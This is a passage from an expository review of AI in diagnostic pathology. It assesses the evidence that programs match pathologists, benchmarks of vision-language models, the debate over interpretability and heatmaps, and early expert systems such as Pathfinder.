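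The evidence behind these abstracts was often weak. Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and six of those took place in working clinics. The median comparison group had five clinicians, four of them experts. Only 14 studies reported how the researchers calculated the sample size. In the median test set, 44% of cases had the disease, a far higher share than in most clinics. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of problems in the analysis.

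Five of the studies, including CAMELYON16 and Google's Gleason study, were about tissue slides. All five used existing slides. Two called in their discussion sections for prospective work, and one, on heart failure, suggested that doctors could already use its program.

Nagendran and colleagues describe a randomised trial that shows why prospective tests matter. A program for diagnosing cataracts in children had been 98% accurate in an earlier test but was 87% accurate in the trial, where senior consultants were 99% accurate.

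### A meta-analysis of digital pathology

*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology: a systematic review and meta-analysis* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) covers 100 studies, found in a search up to June 2022, in which a program diagnosed any disease from whole-slide images. The studies used more than 152,000 images in total. Only 48 had usable counts of correct and incorrect calls, even after the reviewers asked researchers for missing data. Across these 48, pooled sensitivity was 96.3% (95% interval 94.1–97.7) and pooled specificity was 93.3% (90.5–95.4).

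Neither figure compares programs with pathologists. Pathologists' diagnoses, sometimes supported by immunohistochemistry, were the reference standard, and McGenity and colleagues did not pool any scores for human readers. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (Fathima, Narendran and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the review among the evidence that AI can perform comparably to expert pathologists.

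McGenity and colleagues judged the studies with a tailored version of QUADAS-2, a standard tool for assessing bias in studies of diagnostic tests. The results for the 48 pooled studies were poor:

| Area | Studies at high or unclear risk of bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of patients | 42 (88%) |
| Program and how researchers tested it | 33 (69%) |
| Reference standard | 16 (33%), all unclear |
| Flow and timing of cases | 38 (79%), all but one unclear |

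Common problems included cases that researchers had not selected consecutively or at random, no testing on outside data, and doubt about whether the test set contained training slides. When the reviewers also considered how well each study fitted their question, they found at least one area of high or unclear concern in 99 of the 100 studies. "Unclear" often means only that a paper left out details, so the results of those 99 studies are not necessarily wrong. But the reviewers warn that better studies might find lower accuracy.

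A single average for such different tasks would be hard to interpret even if the studies were perfect. The meta-analysis covered 50 programs from 48 studies, and 48 of those programs dealt with cancer. The two for other diseases had an average sensitivity of only 76%, though two programs are too few for a firm conclusion. The 100 studies reviewed included two on coeliac disease, but McGenity and colleagues pooled neither of them, so the 96.3% average is almost no guide to how well programs diagnose it.

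The studies also measured accuracy on different units. More than half of the pooled studies scored small patches of a slide, and most of the others scored whole slides. A program can classify patches accurately and still diagnose slides poorly. For example, a program with 99% specificity on patches will wrongly flag about ten of the patches on a healthy slide that has 1,000. Whether it then misdiagnoses the slide depends on how it combines the patch scores.

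The method of averaging also affects the results. McGenity and colleagues report averages for each specialty, and the mean of these, weighted by the number of programs, is about 92% for sensitivity and about 89% for specificity. Both are roughly four points below the headline figures, probably because the statistical model behind those figures averages the log-odds of a correct call instead of the percentages. If one program has a sensitivity of 99% and another 75%, the simple average is 87%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 94.5%. Both methods are legitimate, but neither average predicts how a given program will perform in a given hospital.

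Programs tested on outside data had a higher average sensitivity (95%) than those without such a test (91%). This does not show that programs do better at unfamiliar hospitals, because the reviewers often had the raw counts only for the internal test. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would raise all the averages.

### What "comparable" meant for ulcerative colitis

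Ulcerative colitis is a long-term inflammation of the colon. The colon can look healed through an endoscope while a biopsy still shows active inflammation, which makes relapse more likely. Doctors therefore want to know whether the tissue itself is in remission.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled histology exhibits comparable accuracy to pathologists in assessing histological remission* (Puga-Tejada, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 studies of programs for this task. Unlike the review by McGenity and colleagues, it also pooled results for pathologists. It had 25 sets of results for programs but only five for pathologists, three of which came from one Japanese study of 135 cases.

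The size of the gap in sensitivity depends on whether the statistical model is fixed-effect, which assumes that every study estimates the same true value, or random-effects, which allows the true value to vary between studies.

| Measure | Model | Pathologists | Programs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Fixed-effect | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| Sensitivity | Random-effects | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
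| Negative predictive value | Random-effects | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Specificity | Random-effects | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The random-effects model is more suitable here because the programs' results varied far more than chance would explain. The fixed-effect figure of 0.98 for pathologists is also odd, since four of the five results behind it were between 0.83 and 0.94. The fifth was 1.00, and it probably received most of the weight because a perfect result appears to have almost no sampling error.

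The paper's title says "comparable", but the programs' pooled sensitivity was eight points lower than the pathologists' in the random-effects model (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold). The reported intervals imply a true gap of roughly 0 to 16 points in the pathologists' favour, so the programs would have failed a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin.

That comparison mixes programs and pathologists who read different slides. Puga-Tejada and colleagues also made seven direct comparisons within the three studies that tested both. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.54, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.01. If pathologists detect 90% of active cases, an odds ratio of 0.54 means the program detects about 83%. The seven comparisons used only five sets of human readings, so they were not fully independent, and the true interval is probably wider.

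According to the abstract, pathologists outperformed the programs on sensitivity and negative predictive value. Specificity, overall agreement and the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) did not differ significantly. But missed inflammation is one of the errors that matter most when a doctor is deciding whether a patient is in remission.

### Rules for reporting and judging studies

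Researchers have responded to these problems with reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should contain, and appraisal tools, which help reviewers decide how far to trust it.

| Name | Used for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Reporting |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for randomised trials | Reporting |
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Reporting |
| CLAIM | AI studies in medical imaging | Reporting |
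| QUADAS-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Appraisal |
| PROBAST+AI | Prediction models | Appraisal |

Most guidelines for reporting and assessing diagnostic AI studies adapt older ones. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for STARD-AI, which builds on the STARD checklist. McGenity and colleagues adapted QUADAS-2 for their review because QUADAS-AI was still in development.

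The STARD checklist has the items most relevant to a claim that a program matches pathologists. It calls for researchers to report how they selected patients, why they chose the reference standard, what clinical information the readers had, whether they fixed the threshold in advance and how they decided on the sample size. It does not prescribe a margin or a minimum number of readers. CONSORT-AI adds items about the people who use a program, such as the expertise they need and how its output affects their decisions. The original PROBAST includes questions on whether a study had enough participants and whether the analysis included all of them.

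QUADAS-2 rates studies on their patients, test, reference standard and timing. None of these areas specifically covers the pathologists compared with the program, so a study could get a good rating even if its pathologists were inexperienced or rushed.

Puga-Tejada and colleagues also used QUADAS-2, and rated all 12 colitis studies they reviewed at low risk of bias in patient selection. McGenity and colleagues gave that rating to only 6 of 48 studies. The colitis studies may have been better, but such a large difference suggests that the two teams also applied different standards.

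Evidence on compliance is limited and mostly comes from outside pathology. Nagendran and colleagues checked their 81 studies against 29 items from TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models, and the median study met 62% of them. The two published randomised trials met 84% and 81% of the CONSORT checklist. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* covers 27 studies from 2011 to 2024 on a swelling at the back of the eye. Most fell short of the CLAIM checklist. The introduction was the only section in which most papers met more than half of the criteria, and the results section was the worst. Some of these studies are older than the checklist, so the shortfalls don't show how many researchers ignored it.

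Journals could enforce compliance. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* notes that many already require the original CONSORT and SPIRIT guidelines, and that acceptance of the AI versions depends on journals adopting them too.

Full reporting makes a weak comparison, such as the coeliac study's, easier to recognise but does not make it stronger.

### General-purpose models in 2026

Each program in these reviews did a narrow task. Newer vision-language models accept images and written questions, and answer in words. Some are general-purpose products, and others are trained for pathology.

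The most detailed comparison with pathologists is by Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026), in *DALPHIN*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a pathology model called PathChat+ on 300 cases from six countries, covering 130 diagnoses. Thirty-one readers (24 pathologists and seven trainees) answered the same questions for some of the cases. The comparison with experts used 115 cases and had six tasks:

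| Task | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the organ or tissue | worse | worse | worse |
| Tumour or not | no significant difference | worse | worse |
| Benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant | no significant difference | no significant difference | worse |
| Name the disease | no significant difference | worse | worse |
| Multiple-choice question | no significant difference | worse | no significant difference |
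| Open question | worse on some measures | no significant difference | worse on some measures |

**Reference.** The pathologist who contributed each case supplied the correct answers, with access to the full slides, the clinical history and any further tests. That pathologist had better evidence than the readers, but each answer usually rests on one person's judgement. For the diagnoses and open questions, Lems and colleagues used software that scores how closely an answer matches the reference answer in wording or meaning. They acknowledge that it can miss medically important distinctions. An answer with one wrong word, such as "benign" for "malignant", might still score highly.

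The study separated specialist from non-specialist readers better than most. Experts had more than ten years of experience in the relevant specialty and were recognized by their peers. All readers could consult textbooks and had no time limit. But only one expert read each case, so the study cannot show how much experts would have disagreed.

No margin was set for how far a model could score below the experts, and "no significant difference" counted in a model's favour even though the comparison was small. On the multiple-choice questions, PathChat+ scored closer to the non-experts than to the experts, yet its difference from the experts was not significant. When asked whether a tumour was benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant, PathChat+ never chose "uncertain" or "in situ" and so got every such case wrong. Because these cases were rare, its score still did not differ significantly from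 the experts' score.

Lems and colleagues included only cases that had a characteristic appearance and that a pathologist could diagnose from routinely stained slides. The contributing pathologists also chose the regions to show, along with a low-resolution overview. Unlike the programs in CAMELYON16, the models therefore did not have to search a whole slide for a small deposit of cancer.

The models made different kinds of error. Across the full set, GPT-5 called 33.5% of malignant tumours benign. Gemini called only 8.9% of malignant tumours benign, but called 19.6% of benign tumours malignant. Lems and colleagues ran both models in September 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models available in late 2026. They published the images and questions but kept the answers private, so others can test newer models without the answers entering training data.

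High scores on newer benchmarks do not establish how models compare with pathologists. *CaseScope*, released in November 2026, contains 4,679 questions based on 1,236 cases from a teaching library and published atlases. Proprietary models scored between 83.2% and 93.2%. In a weaker group, whose best model scored 81.5%, providing the images raised scores by a median of only 3.4 points. Those models could apparently answer many questions from the text alone, so a high score does not necessarily show skill at reading tissue. Atlases also tend to show typical examples, which are more like the clear cases in the 2022 coeliac study than a hospital's routine cases.

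General-purpose models may have an advantage on slides from unfamiliar hospitals. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested how well models judge which tissue images are most alike. Pathology foundation models did well on images from the same source but much worse across slides and hospitals, while general-purpose models remained accurate. The test did not measure diagnosis, but the result fits the earlier evidence that foundation models encode which hospital a slide came from as well as the disease.

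Writing a full report is harder than answering set questions. *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation* (2026) describes a small study of two systems that could browse the web. The researchers observed hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact. They suggest that the training data probably included many written descriptions of diseases but few examples of a pathologist working through a case.

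## Whether a system must be interpretable to be trusted

The 2025 coeliac program applies about 11 million learned numbers to each patch of a slide. Its developers could print all of them, but a pathologist could not tell from the list why a patch scored 0.9 instead of 0.1. Researchers call such a program a black box, and some argue that doctors should not rely on one for diagnosis, however well it performs in tests.

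People who want interpretable programs hope for three different benefits:

1. Proof of performance: seeing how a program works might show that a claim about its accuracy is true.
2. Error detection: an explanation might help a doctor notice that the program is wrong about a particular patient.
3. Reasons: patients and doctors may be entitled to know why a program reached a diagnosis, even if knowing changes nothing.

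A program can provide one of these without the others. For example, a heatmap might satisfy a patient who wants a reason without helping anyone catch a mistake.

### The case for models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from explanations. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can follow its calculation. An explanation, in the usual sense, comes from a second method that imitates or summarises a finished black box. Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and considers explanations a poor substitute.

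One reason is that an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that always matches the black box's output can misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions, although the program never used race. Similarly, an explanation based on short villi might reproduce the coeliac program's diagnoses even if the network relied on some other change that usually accompanies them.

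Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

That evidence comes mostly from tables of data in which each column, unlike a single pixel in an image, means something on its own, such as a person's age. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, but argues that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

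Studies of coeliac disease allow a rough comparison between an interpretable model and a black box. *Interpretable machine learning-based detection of coeliac disease* (Jaeckle, Bryant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses from ratios of named tissue structures and cells. It was right on 96% of 613 slides, compared with 97.5% of 644 for the black box. However, its predictive values imply that it missed about 12 of 88 coeliac slides, while the black box missed four. The interpretable model's test also probably was easier, because it included no slides showing other diseases. Interpretability seems to have reduced accuracy here, though a better interpretable model might narrow the gap.

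The strongest practical argument for looking inside a program is that it can expose shortcuts. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe a skin cancer program whose heatmaps showed that it focused more on surgeons' ink marks than on the growths. Testing on more images from the same clinics might have missed the problem. The essay by Ghassemi and colleagues is part of Oakden-Rayner (2021), *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

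Doctors' preferences also matter, because an accurate program does no good if doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites research on "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the program opaque are especially prone to this.

Suppose pathologists working alone miss ten coeliac cases. A black-box program flags nine of them, but the pathologists accept only three of its corrections. A less accurate but interpretable program flags six, and the pathologists accept five because they can check its measurements. The interpretable program then helps more patients. Experiments are needed to find out whether real pathologists behave this way.

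### Trusting what works

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument against requiring interpretability. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Careful testing justified using these drugs without a known mechanism. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". For the two coeliac programs, that preference would mean about eight more missed cases among 88.

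A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and nearby muscle and lymph nodes, on the theory that taking out more tissue would prevent more recurrences. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, look for a basis for trust other than interpretability. They first argue that using one algorithm to explain another leaves users with the same problem. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, users need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque.

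Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a program's result if it came from a process that is usually right, even if they can't follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability, and the coeliac program has some evidence of every kind except a record of use.

| Evidence | Meaning | Coeliac program |
|---|---|---|
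| Verification and validation | Its results match known answers or observations | 97.5% agreement with Edinburgh's diagnoses |
| Robustness | Its results do not depend on quirks of the model | Similar accuracy at a new hospital, but no test on an unfamiliar scanner |
| History of use | It has succeeded or failed in earlier applications | None reported |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists have assessed it | Comparison with four pathologists on 30 slides |

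Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors may be justified in believing a reliable program's diagnosis, but still need to weigh the risks of treatment and the patient's values before acting on it.

Critics have replied that a reliable program can become unreliable when its surroundings change. Aspirin, by contrast, works by the same mechanism every year. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that correctly learns to expect severe cancers in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the program may overestimate the severity of cancers there. A similar problem could arise when a pathology department buys a new scanner or changes its stain.

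Véliz and colleagues also find a tension in the original argument. Durán and Jongsma say that reliabilism does not require transparency, yet elsewhere they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object to the comparison with drugs for another reason. They argue that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to recognise when the equipment is failing. They also argue that developers can use both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers could first use explanations to reject implausible models.

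These replies give good reasons to keep testing programs and to inspect them, but they don't show that an explanation can establish accuracy. Someone who understood every step of a model based on villus height would still have to test it in Edinburgh to know how often it was right there. Ghassemi and colleagues cite an algorithm that was racially biased because its developers had set it the wrong problem. A completely transparent view of the algorithm did not reveal the bias, which researchers found by comparing its inputs, outputs and patients' outcomes.

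An explanation can undermine a performance claim more easily than it can support one. If heatmaps show that a program relies on ink, its high score will probably drop on unmarked skin. But a program may still classify tissue incorrectly even when the heatmaps highlight the right area.

Heatmaps also reveal some shortcuts more easily than others. A heatmap can highlight pen marks because they are in a particular place, but a hospital's characteristic shade of pink covers the whole section. If the coeliac network had learned to recognise the look of slides from Heartlands, the hospital that supplied most of its coeliac training scans, the heatmap would still have highlighted tissue and might have looked normal. Testing on slides from another hospital is a better way to find that kind of shortcut.

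### How a heatmap is made and what it leaves out

The simplest way to make a heatmap is to use scores the model has already calculated. Jaeckle and colleagues, for example, coloured patches red if the model classified them as coeliac and blue if it classified them as normal.

Developers need other methods for a program that scores a whole image at once. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Others cover parts of the image and record which covered parts change the score most. A third group uses attention, the weights that a network learns to give different patches when it combines them. An attention map shows which patches counted most, but not whether they counted for or against the disease.

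Unlike many others, the coeliac heatmap shows exactly which parts of a slide produced the diagnosis, because it displays the scores that the model averages. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, of which 150 score 0.9 and appear red, and 850 score 0.02. The average is 0.152. If the threshold is 0.096, as in the group's 2022 program, the model diagnoses coeliac disease. Without the 150 red patches, the average would be 0.02 and the model would not diagnose the disease.

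The heatmap doesn't show why the network gave the red patches a score of 0.9. A red patch a quarter of a millimetre wide may contain a flattened villus, extra lymphocytes, a fold and an unusual stain, and any of them could have raised the score. The published heatmap comes from only one of the five models that vote on the diagnosis, so on a slide where the models disagree, such a heatmap could contradict the result.

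A heatmap shows which parts of an image were important to a program's output, but the viewer has to guess which features in those parts the program used. Ghassemi and colleagues call this an "interpretability gap". People tend to assume that the program used the feature they would have used themselves. For example, a highlighted area on a chest X-ray might contain a cloudy patch of lung, the border of the heart and a texture produced by the X-ray machine. A doctor looking for pneumonia will naturally assume that the program used the cloudy patch.

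Rudin illustrates the gap with two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky. One shows the evidence that the image contains a husky and the other shows the evidence that it contains a flute, but they look almost the same. Researchers often publish only the heatmap for the correct answer, which hides this problem.

The coeliac heatmaps can also be interpreted generously. On most coeliac slides, the model marked patches around the edge of the tissue, where pathologists look for damaged villi and extra lymphocytes. Jaeckle and colleagues present this as a similarity to pathologists. The model also marked some patches nearer the centre, and the researchers suggest it might be finding patterns there that most pathologists overlook, which could let it outperform them.

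Both patterns thus count in the program's favour, whether it relies on the same areas as pathologists or on different ones. The edge pattern is encouraging because the normal slides used in training have edges too, so the network could not simply have learned that an edge means disease. The central patches are harder to interpret because they might contain real signs of disease, but they might also be errors or reflect traces of a particular hospital's slides. Pathologists could examine many central patches without knowing the program's scores, or researchers could test whether removing those patches made the diagnoses less accurate.

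Jaeckle and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps are less informative for coeliac disease than for tumours or parasites, which have a definite location. If a heatmap highlights a small tumour, the pathologist can zoom in and identify the cancer cells, which makes the heatmap useful even if it explains nothing. Coeliac damage is more diffuse, so a red area gives the pathologist less to confirm. The group suggests that attention-based methods could improve both accuracy and heatmaps.

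In an interview study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a program to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to draw their attention to suspicious areas. One said that such a program "doesn't have to be very accurate", because a pathologist would examine the area anyway. That examination should catch false alarms, but the pathologist could miss a small cancer if the program leaves it unmarked and they search the rest of the slide less carefully.

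### Testing whether heatmaps reflect the model

A heatmap can look sensible without reflecting anything the network has learned, and Ghassemi and colleagues write that even untrained networks can produce reassuring ones. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing a trained network's learned numbers with random ones. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so a faithful heatmap should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same heatmap as before.

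This is partly because some methods mostly trace outlines in the image. A viewer who sees the outline of an organ concludes that the program has recognised it. The coeliac heatmap would pass Adebayo's test easily, because its colours are the network's scores, which would change if the network were scrambled.

Researchers can also test heatmaps by changing the image instead of the network. In an experiment that Ghassemi and colleagues describe, small, deliberate changes to photographs caused a network to misclassify them, but common types of heatmap stayed much the same. A user who relied on those heatmaps would have had no warning that the classification was now wrong.

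Later researchers adapted such tests for pathology. Julius Hense and colleagues (2024) used one called patch flipping on programs that diagnose or predict from whole slides. It works as follows:

1. The heatmap ranks the patches of a slide by importance.
2. The researchers remove the patches in that order, starting with the most important.
3. After each step, they run the program again and record its score.

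If a heatmap is faithful, removing the patches it ranks as most important should change the model's score quickly. If removing them has no more effect than removing random patches, the heatmap highlights the wrong patches. Hense and colleagues found that tracing a prediction back through the network's layers produced more faithful heatmaps than earlier methods, including attention maps. The improvement was largest for predicting molecular features of tumours, which often have no obvious visible sign that pathologists could compare with the heatmap.

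Passing such a test shows that a heatmap describes the program correctly, but the program may still be misreading the tissue. If the program relies on a hospital's pen marks, for example, a faithful heatmap should highlight them.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

A doctor can't tell from an algorithm's overall reliability which of its diagnoses are wrong. *From understanding to justifying*, a 2024 paper that applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. The coeliac program disagreed with the reference diagnosis on 16 Edinburgh scans. A pathologist using it would want to know which diagnoses to question, and the overall figure of 97.5% doesn't identify them.

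Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations provide that clue in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure, using descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that associated pneumonia with being 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions, which for the biased models could highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

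Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from the biased model. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with them (the table's figures are rounded, so they differ slightly), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped moderately, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The result applies to heatmaps on X-rays and may not hold for explanations that name a specific finding.

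Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of explanation with 116 dermatologists. The dermatologists diagnosed images of melanomas and moles first without help, then with a program's diagnosis, and finally with both a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as irregular pigment, and marked them on the image.

The program's diagnosis raised the dermatologists' average accuracy from about 66% to 72%. Adding the explanation raised it to about 73%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. With the explanation, however, the dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the program more.

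Interpretable models can have the same problem. Ghassemi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This complicates Rudin's position, because an interpretable model is faithful by design, but a person still needs the time and attention to check it. A pathologist who sees three measurements on each of 60 slides may soon stop questioning them.

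Cinà and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but think they apply mainly to images. When a model uses a patient's health record, an explanation might single out high blood sugar, and a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, whereas highlighted pixels don't allow the same check. Cinà and colleagues recommend better training and design, and compare abandoning explanations to abandoning p-values because many researchers misuse them. On this view, a pathology program should point to something a pathologist can verify, such as a lymphocyte count. Researchers would still need to show that pathologists catch more errors when given the count.

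### More trust and better-placed trust

Many studies test whether explanations increase trust. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them and how clinicians interpret them. Whether the effect is good depends on how trustworthy the program is.

Suppose a program diagnoses 90 of 100 slides correctly. For each slide, a pathologist either accepts the program's diagnosis or does a thorough review, which always finds the right answer.

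| | Correct diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 80 |
| Reassuring explanation | 86 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 95 |
| Informative explanation | 79 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 80 |

The reassuring explanation increases trust the most, but it also raises the number of errors that reach patients from five to nine. The informative one leaves total trust unchanged and cuts the errors to one. The reassuring explanation might still rank first on a questionnaire about trust. To find out which explanation is better, researchers need to include cases where the program is wrong and record how often people accept its answer.

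In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel similarly agreed that people should promote only "warranted trust", meaning trust with good grounds. For a slide-reading program, those grounds would include tests on patients and scanners similar to those it will be used with.

Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for how doctors rely on a program. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a 2026 paper on clinicians' reasoning, compares trusting a colleague, who can break a commitment, with relying on a bridge, which can only fail. On one view, a program is like the bridge, so doctors can rely on it but can't properly trust it. The paper also describes another account, which defines trusting a program as relying on it while checking it less. Under this definition, the more pathologists trust a program, the less likely they are to notice when it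 fails. How often this happens in hospitals is a separate question.

### What patients and doctors want to know

Patients may want reasons even if the reasons don't improve diagnosis. In 2024, Jaeckle, Bryant and colleagues, the group behind the coeliac programs, surveyed 192 patients in partnership with the charity Coeliac UK. They found that 67% expressed strong trust in hypothetical AI tools for diagnosis and 5% weak trust. Patients also repeatedly stressed that explainability was important.

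About two-thirds therefore expressed strong trust in a tool that did not yet exist and that nobody could have explained to them. This suggests that many patients value explanations without making them a condition of trust. The evidence is limited because the paper does not give the wording of the questions or the number of patients who asked for explanations. In the Cambridge press release on the 2025 program, Florian Jaeckle suggests that patients are receptive partly because they have had delays and difficulties in getting a diagnosis. He adds that clinicians often raise explainability too.

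People may also answer differently when they have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which members of the public discussed this choice. Participants were less likely to favour explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. The coeliac patients' wish for explanations does not show that they would accept more missed diagnoses to get them.

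The law provides some support for a right to reasons but leaves open what would satisfy that right. Ghassemi and colleagues describe EU data protection law as entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind automated decisions. A heatmap might count as information, yet a patient could learn very little from it. The law's requirements are also less clear when a program only advises and a pathologist makes the decision.

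An explanation of how a program reached a diagnosis is different from a justification, which gives good grounds for believing the diagnosis. A coeliac patient who asks "Why do you think I have this?" probably wants a justification. The doctor can point to flattened villi, extra lymphocytes and raised antibodies without explaining how the network works. If the pathologist can't find any such evidence and the program still classifies the case as coeliac disease, the doctor can justify the diagnosis only by the program's track record.

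Some reasons for requiring interpretability concern values more than evidence. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on hidden assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, which would make it hard for the patient to give informed consent. Durán and Jongsma think the real problem in such cases is a lack of choice. A program could list several treatments with their risks, and the doctor and patient could discuss them without understanding the algorithm.

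Diagnostic programs contain value judgements too. The rule that set the coeliac program's threshold weights a one-point change in sensitivity the same as one in specificity. With Edinburgh's 88 coeliac and 556 other scans, this treats one missed case as about as bad as six false alarms. Patients might prefer a different balance. Developers can disclose this weighting, and hospitals can debate it, even if nobody can explain the 11 million numbers used to compute each score.

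## Turning pathologists' knowledge into explicit measurements

Pathologists can justify a diagnosis of coeliac disease by pointing to flattened villi and extra lymphocytes, but they often recognise a disease before they can say which features they relied on. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of recognising a face. An earlier book by Polanyi describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, and the experts' remarks seem to refer to nothing. After weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see what they are describing.

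What a neural network learns from examples is at least as hard to put into words as a pathologist's skill. To build a program that pathologists can check, developers have to make some of the pathologists' knowledge explicit, for example by asking them for probabilities or measuring the structures they name.

### Pathfinder and its 14,000 probabilities

In the 1980s, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani began building Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. It covered more than 60 diseases, including cancers and harmless reactions that look much like them. The user looked through a microscope and reported features from a list of about 100. Pathfinder then calculated the probability of each disease from those reports, without processing any images.

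The calculation used Bayes' rule, which for two diseases, A and B, is:

odds of A over B after seeing a feature = odds before × (share of A cases with the feature / share of B cases with it)

Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and a feature appears in 80% of A cases and 20% of B cases. Seeing it makes A four times as likely as B, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 80%.

Getting the numbers from an expert was the hard part. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for the fourth version Heckerman and an expert spent 8 hours agreeing on a vocabulary, 35 hours working out which features depended on which, and 40 hours on about 14,000 probabilities, or roughly ten seconds each. To make this easier, the expert compared pairs of diseases that pathologists tend to confuse and judged how well each feature separated them.

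Earlier versions had two problems. The expert had given some rare findings a probability of zero for a disease, so seeing one ruled out that disease no matter what else the slide showed. The program also treated features as independent. If two features each favoured disease A by four to one, it multiplied the odds and got 16 to one. But if the second feature almost always accompanies the first, it adds almost no information, so the odds should stay near four to one. The fourth version accounted for such dependencies between features.

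Heckerman and Nathwani tested the program on 53 cases that other doctors had referred to a lymph node specialist. In a blind evaluation, an expert scored the program's diagnoses out of 10. The version that assumed independence averaged 7.9, and the one that allowed for links averaged 8.9. In 1992, they concluded that the better version was at least as accurate as the expert whose knowledge it contained. This is plausible, because a program can combine dozens of probabilities without leaving any out. However, the program covered more diseases than there were test cases, and the standard was again an expert's opinion.

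Pathfinder made explicit how an expert weighs features, but users still had to recognise the features themselves. A pathologist who misjudged the shape of a cell cluster would give the program a wrong input. Intellipath, a commercial product that grew out of the project, came with a videodisc library of pictures that showed users what the terms in the vocabulary meant.

### Grading scales

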